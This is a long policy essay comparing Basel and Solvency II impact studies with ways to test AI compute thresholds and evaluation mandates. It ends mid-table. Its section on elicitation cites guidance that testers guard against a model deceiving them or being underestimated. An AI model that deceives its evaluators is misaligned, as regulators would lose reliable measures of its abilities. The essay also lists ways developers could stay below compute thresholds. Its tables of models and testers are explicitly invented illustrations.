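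The agencies kept the leverage requirement, which had no expiry date. Eubanks explains that under a 1991 law, regulators must order a bank to rebuild its capital if its leverage ratio falls below 3% or 4%, depending on the type of bank. That makes it harder for a supervisor to give a weak bank more time. The leverage requirement also meant that a bank whose risk-weighted requirement fell sharply under Basel II might be unable to use much of the reduction.

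### The 10% trigger

In September 2006, the agencies published their formal proposal, which added a system-wide safeguard. If total minimum capital across the banks using the new rules fell by 10% or more, ignoring the transitional floors, the agencies would treat the drop as a material reduction and change the formulas or another part of the rule.

QIS 4, the agencies' own study, implied that required capital would fall by just over 10% even with the 1.06 scaling factor. The rule would therefore have needed revising as soon as it took effect, unless banks' estimates rose once they had finished their systems and accounted for a downturn.

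Banks objected that their foreign competitors faced no such limit. A bank could also spend years building models and then see the formula change because other banks had reported low figures. Requirements fall in good years, so a fixed 10% limit could force a revision during a boom, even though the next recession would have made it unnecessary. But the limit was the only part of the plan that defined "roughly level" with a number, which the Basel Committee had never done.

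When the agencies agreed on the final rule in July 2007, they dropped the trigger and promised instead to publish a study of the new framework after the second transitional year. A supervisor could let a bank leave the third year only if the study had found no material deficiencies, the agencies had fixed those it found, or the supervisor published its reasons for disagreeing. Without a numerical threshold, what counted as "material" was again a matter of judgement.

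After the crisis, Congress took most of that judgement away. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred regulators from letting a large bank's requirement fall below the level set by the ordinary rules, which made the temporary floor permanent. The parallel run, meant to last at least a year, went on much longer. Supervisors released the first eight banking groups from it in 2014, and those groups have since had to calculate their requirements both ways and meet the higher figure.

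### Liquidity rules with a built-in observation period

For its first international liquidity rules, the Basel Committee planned the revisions in advance. A bank can have plenty of capital and still fail if depositors and lenders demand their money faster than it can sell assets. The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets a bank could sell quickly with the cash it would lose in a month of stress:

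liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days

The committee published the rule in December 2010 with a minimum of 100%. It set an observation period, in which banks would report the ratio without having to meet it. The committee would make any changes by mid-2013, and the minimum would apply from January 2015. A second rule, the net stable funding ratio, compares a bank's long-term funding with the amount its assets require over a year. Any revisions to it were due by mid-2016, and it would take effect in January 2018.

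An impact study published alongside the rules had shown that, at the end of 2009, large banks' coverage ratios averaged 83% and the 263 banks studied were together about €1.7 trillion short of liquid assets. By the end of 2011, the large banks' average had reached only 91%.

In January 2013 the committee relaxed the rule. It let banks count some shares, lower-rated company bonds and mortgage securities for up to 15% of their liquid assets. It also lowered its assumptions about how much money would leave, including cutting the assumed monthly outflow of uninsured deposits from non-financial companies from 75% to 40%. A bank with 100 of those deposits, 60 of liquid assets and no other cash flows would have a ratio of 80% under the 2010 version (60 ÷ 75) and 150% under the 2013 version (60 ÷ 40).

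The committee kept the January 2015 start but lowered the first minimum to 60%, with the requirement rising by ten points a year to 100% in 2019. Its governing body wanted to avoid restricting lending while economies were recovering, particularly in Europe, where banks were under strain. At the end of 2012, large banks averaged 119% on the revised definition. As with QIS 2.5, that average reflects changes in both the rule and the banks, without separating the two.

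Banks' reports from calm months could not show whether the revised assumptions were better. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender that relied on uninsured company deposits, withdrew about a quarter of its deposits in a single day and asked for far more the next morning. The bank was an extreme case, and American regulators had not applied the full ratio to it, but its deposits left much faster than the assumed outflow of 40% over a month.

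The committee revised the second ratio in 2014 without changing its international start date, but the United States and the European Union did not apply it until mid-2021. Governments can adopt a standard late even when an observation period fixes when the committee stops changing it.

### Solvency II and the insurers' long promises

European insurance regulators ran five impact studies between 2005 and 2010 for Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers. The EU adopted the main law in 2009, before the fifth study, and planned to apply it from late 2012. More than 2,500 insurers took part in the fifth study, and about 15% of them would not have met the new capital requirement.

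The hardest problem concerned life insurers that had promised fixed payments decades ahead. Under Solvency II, insurers value these promises at current market interest rates, so a small change in rates can greatly change their value. A promise to pay 100 in 30 years is worth 55.2 today at a rate of 2% and 47.7 at 2.5%. An insurer holding 50 in assets against that promise is insolvent at 2% but has a surplus at 2.5%.

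During the euro crisis, nervous investors drove down the prices of many bonds. An insurer that planned to hold its bonds until they matured would lose money only if the issuers defaulted, but its assets would still shrink on paper while its liabilities stayed the same. Insurers wanted to offset such falls by raising the discount rate on their liabilities. Supervisors worried that a generous adjustment would hide real losses.

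The EU's lawmakers could not agree on how large the adjustment should be, so in 2012 they asked the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, for another study. In early 2013 more than 400 insurers calculated their position under 13 combinations of measures. That June EIOPA recommended replacing one proposed adjustment with a simpler one. In November lawmakers reached a deal that included a 16-year transition for old contracts, and they postponed the rules' start to January 2016.

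The study took about five months from the first calculations to the report, but the rules' start date moved by more than three years. Much of the rest of the delay was political, because negotiators were already stuck on the issue when they ordered the study. The study gave them the figures they had lacked for each option. EIOPA also helped by asking insurers and national supervisors to begin preparing in 2014, so the industry did not spend the extra time waiting.

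### Monitoring that never stops

The Basel Committee has made its impact study permanent. Twice a year since 2011, banks have reported what the full Basel III rules would require of them, whether or not their own country has adopted those rules. The estimates in the Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025* treat every requirement as fully in force and assume no change in banks' profits, capital or lending after the reporting date. They also leave out the extra capital that supervisors may demand from a particular bank.

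The latest results, published in September 2026, cover the end of 2025. The final rules would raise minimum core capital at large international banks by 2.2% on average, up from an estimate of 1.7% six months earlier (Alves, 2026, *Basileia III*, in the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico). The committee attributed most of the change to a wider sample of banks. Total assets in the sample rose from €58.9 trillion to €69.2 trillion in six months, an increase that ordinary growth could hardly explain.

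*Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the estimated increase in capital requirements for the very largest banks had risen from about 0.3% to 1.8% in the second half of 2025, the highest since 2023. A regulator deciding whether to postpone a rule should look at figures for the same banks in both periods before reacting to a change of that size. Data errors can also affect the results. In November 2025 the Basel Committee republished its figures for the end of 2024, less than four weeks after they first came out, because one jurisdiction's corrected data had changed the average impact.

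Banks' remaining capital shortfall is the more useful figure for setting a deadline. Alves put the large banks' combined shortfall under the full rules at €1.2 billion. In mid-2011 it was about €486 billion, measured against the earlier and in some ways easier 2010 rules. Banks had most of a decade to retain profits and issue shares, and monitoring let supervisors watch the gap close. Liquidity has also improved. The average coverage ratio is now 136.6%, the average stable funding ratio is 123.3%, and every bank in the sample meets both minimums.

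A lack of capital is therefore a poor reason to delay the remaining rules, yet many governments are late with them. The committee finished Basel III in December 2017 and planned to start it in 2022. Because of the pandemic, it moved the start to 2023, with the output floor reaching its full level in 2028. In March 2026 its governing body said that about 75% of jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026). The United States is the most important jurisdiction that has yet to implement them.

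### The American dispute since 2023

In July 2023, the US agencies proposed a version of the final Basel III rules that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19%. They estimated this largely from data that banks had supplied for earlier exercises, including the international monitoring. The Federal Reserve did not ask banks to calculate the effects of the actual proposal until October, and it set a deadline of 16 January 2024, the day the public comment period closed.

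The public had to comment on this draft before seeing the main figures, and banks made this one of their objections. In Basel II, the committee had published results that critics could use in arguing over the next draft. The proposal drew more than 350 comment letters and an organised industry campaign, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lower requirements. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined changes that would have cut the increase for the largest banks to 9%, but the agencies never issued that version.

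The agencies changed direction after Barr gave up the vice chair's post in early 2025. He stayed on the board, but Michelle Bowman took over supervision with the stated aim of leaving total capital about where it was. In March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and published a replacement, which would lower capital requirements by about 4.8% for the largest banks and by nearly 8% for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. Bowman said in a speech that month that the new proposals would use a single set of calculations. For the largest banks, this would end the double calculation that grew out of the Basel II parallel run.

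The estimated change in capital requirements for the largest banks moved from +19% to +9% to −4.8% in less than three years. Estimates had swung by a similar amount between QIS 2 and QIS 2.5, but in the direction of a target the committee had announced in advance, whereas this time the target itself changed. Officials can use a data collection to estimate how a draft would affect capital requirements, and bank lobbyists can quote the result, but neither explains why the acceptable increase fell from 19% to below zero. R Street attributes the shift to "changing political tides". It also describes the new plan as holding to capital neutrality, although the plan includes cuts of 5% and 8%.

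The board approved the package six to one, with Barr dissenting. He warned that it could "harm the resilience of banks and the U.S. financial system" and that departing from the international rules on market risk could set off a race between countries to lower capital requirements. R Street replies that markets judge a bank's risk faster and better than a committee of regulators. That is doubtful for banks because, as Eubanks explains, deposit insurance gives most depositors little reason to watch how much risk their bank takes, and governments set minimum capital partly to make up for this.

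The 2026 proposal has no start date, although Bowman said in September 2025 that the agencies aimed to finalise and implement the rule before 2028 (PwC, *Our Take*, 2025). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that banks' risk teams would struggle to secure resources for the work without a date. An AI developer asked to prepare for a testing duty with no start date would have the same trouble justifying the staff.

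Comments closed in mid-June 2026. R Street expected a final rule no earlier than the end of the year and a phased start in 2027. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rule and a new surcharge for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Bowman argued that the rule should be finished because banks need certainty to plan their capital over the long term.

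### What delay bought and what it cost

The American decision of 2005 is the strongest example in favor of delay. On the international schedule, the bank in the earlier table could have cut its requirement to 90 in 2008 and 80 in 2009, during the worst financial crisis in decades. The American plan would have kept it at 100 and then 95, and in practice the long parallel run kept it at 100 in both years. The agencies held back the cuts because their study showed large reductions they could not yet explain, not because they foresaw the crisis.

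That benefit was limited because the delay preserved a minimum that was too low, and several large American banks needed rescuing while they were subject to it. The delay also kept Basel I's incentive to sell good loans and keep bad ones. Postponing a rule that would have lowered capital was prudent, but the same reasoning works against postponing a rule meant to raise capital or close a loophole, because the public bears the risk the rule was meant to remove until it takes effect.

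Market risk is the clearest example. The Basel Committee took three years to revise its 2016 trading-book rules, which were meant to raise capital requirements, and the revision corrected some errors. Delays since then have had little to do with study results. The EU has postponed its market-risk rules twice, most recently to January 2027, mainly because the United States had not acted and European banks feared a disadvantage. Britain moved its wider Basel III package to the same date for a similar reason.

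Delay also penalizes firms that prepare early. A bank that prepared early for the 2008 date had paid for systems it could not yet use, while a bank that had done little lost nothing. If regulators postpone a rule because many firms are not ready, firms that dislike the rule learn to prepare slowly. QIS 4 was open to this problem, since its results varied partly because banks had not finished their systems, and only the banks could finish them.

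The liquidity coverage ratio dealt with unready banks better than Basel II did. Banks knew from 2010 that a minimum would apply in January 2015 and that the committee would stop changing it in 2013. Being unready could get them a softer requirement, and did, but it could not get them another year without one. To keep the date, the committee started the minimum at 60%, a level the average large bank had already passed.

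## Testing a compute threshold

A capital rule gives each bank its own requirement, which a regulator can adjust by a few percent, whereas a compute threshold only divides AI models into those subject to extra duties and those that are not. A study of a compute threshold therefore has to find out which models fall on each side, and whether those above it are the ones the regulator meant to cover.

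### The thresholds in law

By December 2026, three jurisdictions had a threshold in force for the most powerful models, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027.

| | Threshold | Further test | In force from | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can add a model below the line, and a developer can contest the classification of one above it | August 2025 | The Commission |
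| California | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties only for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | The legislature |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | The same revenue test | January 2027 | The legislature |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | The model must also be state of the art and able to cause widespread, serious harm | January 2026 | The government, by decree |

EU lawmakers reached their final agreement in December 2023. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think the lawmakers probably chose 10^25 to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The threshold now has consequences because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models,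 block market access*).

The 10^26 threshold goes back at least to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the order required developers to report their safety-testing results for any model above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT still cited the number in its release on the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry explained that it had looked at technical progress and at foreign rules, and gave the American 10^26 as its example of the latter.

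These governments differ in how easily they could act on a study's results. The AI Act directs the Commission to keep its threshold up to date, which it can do without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states object. South Korea's number is in a decree. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it too wrote the number into the statute. The EU and South Korea are closest to the position of the Basel Committee, which could change its numbers between rounds because no legislature had to vote each time.

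### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. The formula below is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model first predicts what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10^11 parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, therefore needs:

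6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the EU line. But developers usually continue training after this main run, called pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. If later training adds 15%, the total is 1.035 × 10^25 and the model crosses the line. Any addition above about 11% would be enough. Erben and colleagues estimate that such training made up about 20% of the total compute for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

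The extra 15% should count, because the AI Act's explanatory text covers activities that improve a model's capabilities before release. But to save developers paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let them leave out smaller steps that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The reinforcement learning is 13% of the total (1.35 ÷ 10.35), so the developer could leave it out and report 9 × 10^24, and the paperwork exemption would then decide whether the law applied.

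The developer can also work from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 9 × 10^24 operations if they run for 26 days at 40% of peak speed. The two methods seldom agree this closely. Across 23 models with enough published detail, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates and taking the geometric mean. If the hardware estimate in the example were 1.4 times higher, it would be 1.26 × 10^25 and the geometric mean would be 1.06 × 10^25. Even without the reinforcement learning, the model would be below the threshold by one method and above it by the other.

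Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, faced a case like this with Inflection-2.5. The developer, Inflection, reported that the model used 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10^24 operations based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But the older Inflection-2 had used 10^25 operations and performed worse, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as many.

Some differences matter less. About 5% of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used very long texts, which take more compute per token than the formula assumes, but the formula's estimate (3.8 × 10^25 operations) was only 6% below that of a detailed calculation (4.06 × 10^25). Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones.

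### Choosing a target

Without a baseline like Basel II's old capital requirement, the regulator has to decide what it wants to catch before the first round.

The Commission has already shown, with a lower threshold, how much a target helps. The AI Act places lighter duties on all "general-purpose" models, and the Commission needed a compute threshold to identify them. It was aiming at models with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Its consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), raised this to 10^23. The Commission explained that the examples below 10^23 in its reference list were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative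 of what the law should cover. By the formula above, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. With a target and a list of cases, the Commission raised the threshold tenfold in about three months. This was a small recalibration of the Basel kind, except that it used reference examples instead of returns from developers.

For the higher line, Erben and colleagues suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator has limited staff to examine them. A study could easily check whether a line covers that many models, but a model just outside the group isn't necessarily safe. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. To measure them, a regulator would have to choose tests for dangerous abilities and decide what score counts as high.

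A capability target, with a cap on the number of models caught to limit workload, fits the purpose of the law better. For example, the regulator could aim to miss no more than one in twenty of the models that match the previous year's best on its tests, while catching no more than 20 new models a year. Other numbers might be better, but the regulator should publish its targets before it sees any results, which the Basel Committee never did for total capital.

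### The first round

Each developer would list every model it had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in the past two years, including those it used only internally. This floor is well below the thresholds under test because the study has to include the models they would miss. For each model, the developer would report compute under three counting rules:

- Pre-training only covers the main training run.
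- All training adds reinforcement learning and other later steps.
- Inherited compute also adds the training of any larger model from which the developer derived this one.

The second rule has to cover the compute a model uses to generate its own training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the total.

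Developers would also run the regulator's tests on each model, so the regulator could see which models below a threshold were as capable as those above it. The table shows six invented models, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Pre-training only | All training | With inherited compute | Capable on the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the largest | 300 | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| B | 90 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
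| C, an older model | 40 | 44 | 44 | No |
| D, an older model | 12 | 13 | 13 | No |
| E, the boundary case | 9 | 10.35 | 10.35 | Yes |
| F, a small model derived from B | 3 | 5 | 125 | Yes |

The regulator would then apply three lines to these figures: 10^25, 10^26 and a relative line at one tenth of the largest run.

| Counting rule | 10^25 | 10^26 | One tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
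| Pre-training only | 4 caught, 2 capable missed | 1 caught, 3 capable missed | 3 caught, 2 capable missed |
| All training | 5 caught, 1 capable missed | 2 caught, 2 capable missed | 3 caught, 2 capable missed |
| With inherited compute | 6 caught, 0 capable missed | 3 caught, 1 capable missed | 4 caught, 1 capable missed |

With a threshold of 10^25, the regulator would spend effort on two older models that its tests show are less capable. With a threshold of 10^26, it would miss the boundary case under every counting rule. Counting inherited compute catches model F at all three thresholds, so a regulator that varied only the threshold would overlook the better fix. Because each rule has its own row, the regulator can see the effect of each change separately, unlike in QIS 2.5.

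Real returns would also include costs, totalled for each developer as well as each model, because a company with several covered models can share some of the work. On The Future Society's estimates, compliance for three models at 10^24 would cost €2.47 million if they belonged to three companies. It would cost €1.75 million, or 29% less, if they belonged to one company that could share all its documentation and quality management. Multiplying an average cost by the number of models would therefore overstate the burden on large developers.

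### How quickly a fixed line ages

The study would cover a single point in time, but the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that growth to the end of 2028. It assumes that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, that 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models, and that developers divide it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts. The 2024 figures use the largest training run in the paper's data for that year.

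| Year | Above 10^25, total by year end | Above 10^26, total by year end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The forecasts for 2028 have wide ranges, from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and from 45 to 148 above 10^26. Some of these models may also not be covered by a particular law, for example because the developer releases them only in China.

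The counts so far fit the forecast. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP up to mid-2025, close to 34, the midpoint between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Two of the listed models have estimates above 10^26, which is between the forecasts of zero and seven for those dates. But Epoch AI could not estimate compute for eight of the 33 and could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list, so the true count above 10^25 could have been as high as 55. Developers publish too little for outsiders to do better. When Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Returns from developers would remove most of this uncertainty.

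For the start of 2027, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's median is 24. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems because both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, which covers only notable models and so may leave out many smaller ones.

On Kumar and Manning's figures, a 10^26 threshold would cover 81 models by the end of 2028, about as many as the 10^25 threshold would cover by the end of 2026. Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would therefore delay reaching that number by about two years. New models above 10^26 would number 7 in 2025, 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, so only 2026 would fall within Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20 models. They propose reviewing the threshold twice a year.

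The threshold ages because the largest training runs keep growing. The compute they use grows four to five times a year, or tenfold in 17 to 20 months. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about five times the EU threshold. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 times the threshold.

A relative threshold does not become outdated in this way, and it is forecast to keep catching 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer planning a model could not be sure where the threshold would be at release. One company's very large run would also raise the threshold for everyone else. If the largest run rose from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27, a model at 10^26 would no longer be covered by the rules, although it was just as capable as before. Basing the threshold on the trend across several large runs would reduce this problem, and the regulator could publish the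 resulting number in advance each year.

There is also a reason to lower a fixed threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable, but each increase exempts models with greater capabilities. Regulators can see this effect if they count the capable models the threshold misses, but not if they only aim to cover a set number of models.

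Growth in training compute could also slow. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025 and strengthened doubts about ever larger pre-training runs, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. A fixed threshold would then go out of date more slowly, but only because developers were improving their models in ways that add little to pre-training compute.

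### Staying below the line

A threshold also gives developers a reason to improve a model in ways that don't count toward it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four, from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is the most familiar way to gain capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the larger model uses to produce training signals for the smaller one, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The Commission does count the original model's training compute for a distilled version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). New York's original text covered distilled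 models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

Reusable synthetic data makes distillation harder to define. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate it, because the same data can train many models. The AI Act's explanatory text, however, lists synthetic data among the things to count. If a developer saved a large model's answers as a general dataset and then trained a small model on them, it could argue that it had used synthetic data rather than distillation. In one experiment Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on such data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% on a mathematics test, using about 2% more compute.

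Companies can also split training between them. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original used 3 × 10^25, a second company could add almost 10^25, nearly the whole EU threshold, without reaching a third. Merging models raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest model in a merger. Ten merged models at 9 × 10^24 each would count as 9 × 10^24, although the developers had used 9 × 10^25 in total. Erben and colleagues have seen no evidence that anyone merges models to avoid a threshold, and would change the rule if someone did.

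The threshold does not count compute used to run the model after training. By the formula's logic, the example model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14. If the model reasons through a million tokens first, it uses about 1,000 times as much compute and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* finds no existing regime that attaches a duty to compute used to run a model.

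Finally, a developer could underreport its compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures. Comparing a developer's two estimates would expose a large lie, and Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer whose true figure is 1.5 × 10^25 could report 9 × 10^24 without attracting suspicion. Records from cloud companies would help, though about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

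### Backstops and the second round

A backstop should bring in models that the compute count misses. Of the laws in force, only the EU's does this, by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. South Korea's law also has tests beyond compute, but as Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a model must meet all three conditions, so the extra tests can only exclude models above the threshold.

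California's revenue test also narrows who is covered, since a small company with a very capable model escapes the heavier duties. New York copied it to replace a test based on compute costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A revenue test would be more useful against avoidance as an alternative to the compute line because, like Basel III's output floor, it relies on a number that a firm cannot lower by changing its own calculations. But revenue indicates little about danger, and a large retailer that fine-tuned a small model for customer service would meet the test. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the revenue test to developers with a model above some lower compute line.

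In the second round, the regulator would put its revised definition to the same developers. Suppose it chose 10^26 with inherited compute, and required a short capability test for models between 10^25 and 10^26. Among the six invented models, compute alone would catch A, B and F. The short test would cover C, D and E, and only E would go on to the full duties. If the full duties cost €1 million a model and the short test €100,000, the total would be:

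(4 × €1 million) + (3 × €0.1 million) = €4.3 million

A 10^25 threshold that counts inherited compute would also miss nothing, but it would put all six models under the full duties at a cost of €6 million.

This comparison favors the revised definition, because the regulator designed it after seeing those six models. The second round should therefore include models that developers have released or started training since the first. The regulator should also ask developers, in confidence, what they plan to train in the coming year and whether the definition would change those plans. The Basel studies left out changes of this kind.

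Like banks, developers would have reasons to overstate costs and understate test results while the rule is a draft, and to understate compute once it binds. The regulator can compare what a developer reports in the study with its later legal notification for the same model, and should tell developers in advance that it will.

### The case against a compute threshold

Some critics would not calibrate the threshold at all, because they think compute is the wrong thing to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* cites Hooker for the argument that compute is a poor proxy for risk. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds "blunt" and argues for oversight based on how systems perform.

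The best evidence against compute thresholds is that capability now depends less on pre-training than it did when lawmakers chose them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, since reinforcement learning and inference compute have both grown in importance. Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, agree that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They also accept that researchers poorly understand how capability relates to risk, so a threshold that tracked capability perfectly could still fail to track risk.

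Later training that uses little compute does not always change a model much, however. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, one later training stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's training compute. It raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Most of the model's capability still came from the earlier, compute-intensive training.

The strongest reply is that a developer can estimate compute before the model exists. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can be confident one to three weeks before the main training run starts that they will cross the threshold. A regulator that waited for test results would learn about a dangerous model only after the developer had trained it, and perhaps used it internally. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold exempts most small companies without anyone having to examine them. Heim and Koessler,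 whom Kumar and Manning cite, defend compute thresholds on these grounds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

This reply works only if the filter misses few capable models, and the first round would measure that. In the invented example, two models fall under the 10^25 line because the count covers only pre-training compute. It leaves out later training for one and distillation for the other, and a better counting rule catches both. If real returns looked like that, the regulator could keep the threshold and correct the count. If many models well below the line were as capable as those above it for no reason that any counting rule could capture, Hooker would be right, and the regulator would need a different trigger.

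## Testing an evaluation mandate

If training compute proves a poor trigger for extra duties, the obvious replacement is a test result, which an evaluation mandate relies on anyway. But a score depends partly on who runs the test, just as the capital requirement for an identical mortgage in QIS 4 depended on which bank calculated it. A trial run could measure how much scores vary with the tester before any developer's release depends on one.

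### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed evaluation duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not name any. The detail is in the safety chapter of a code of practice. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few developers that Article 55 covers. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can follow the code or show compliance in another way.

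The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) often requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. The code also covers elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must try not to underestimate the model or let it deceive them, and must match the abilities of people who might misuse it. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

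None of this settles how many attempts a model gets at a task or what score is too high. A developer and the Commission's AI Office could therefore test the same model, both follow the code, and get different results. This could happen soon, since the AI Office can now evaluate models itself and demand the access it needs, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

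Other laws specify less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests. With each new model, they must also summarise the results and the role of any outside evaluators. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and South Korea's law requires developers above its threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US federal government finalised a framework for testing models' hacking ability in August 2026, but participation is voluntary.

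### Five testers and one model

Suppose a regulator wants to go further and make release depend on a test score. The test has 100 hacking tasks, and the score is the number a model completes. A developer may release a model that scores below 50, but must add safeguards before releasing one that scores 50 or more.

Before the rule binds, the regulator asks five testers to run the test on the same model using their usual methods. Each reports its score, how much work it put into elicitation, what access it had to the model, what the test cost and whether the model passed. The figures here are invented.

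| Tester | Score | Staff days on elicitation | Model version | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 2 | Public, refuses some tasks | €20,000 | Pass |
| B | 44 | 5 | Public, refuses some tasks | €35,000 | Pass |
| C | 52 | 10 | Safeguards off | €60,000 | Fail |
| D | 57 | 15 | Safeguards off | €90,000 | Fail |
| E | 61 | 25 | Safeguards off, reasoning visible | €145,000 | Fail |

Whether the model passes depends on the tester. A developer free to choose would hire A, who is the cheapest and the most likely to pass the model, so competition would lead testers to put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

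Scores rise with effort and access, but effort and access also rise together, so the table cannot show which matters more. QIS 2.5 had the same flaw when banks tested several changes at once. The regulator should ask C to repeat the test on the public version and change nothing else. If C's score falls from 52 to 45, refusals account for about seven points.

### Separating model, tester and chance

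Next, each tester runs the test on two more models.

| Tester | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Tester's average |
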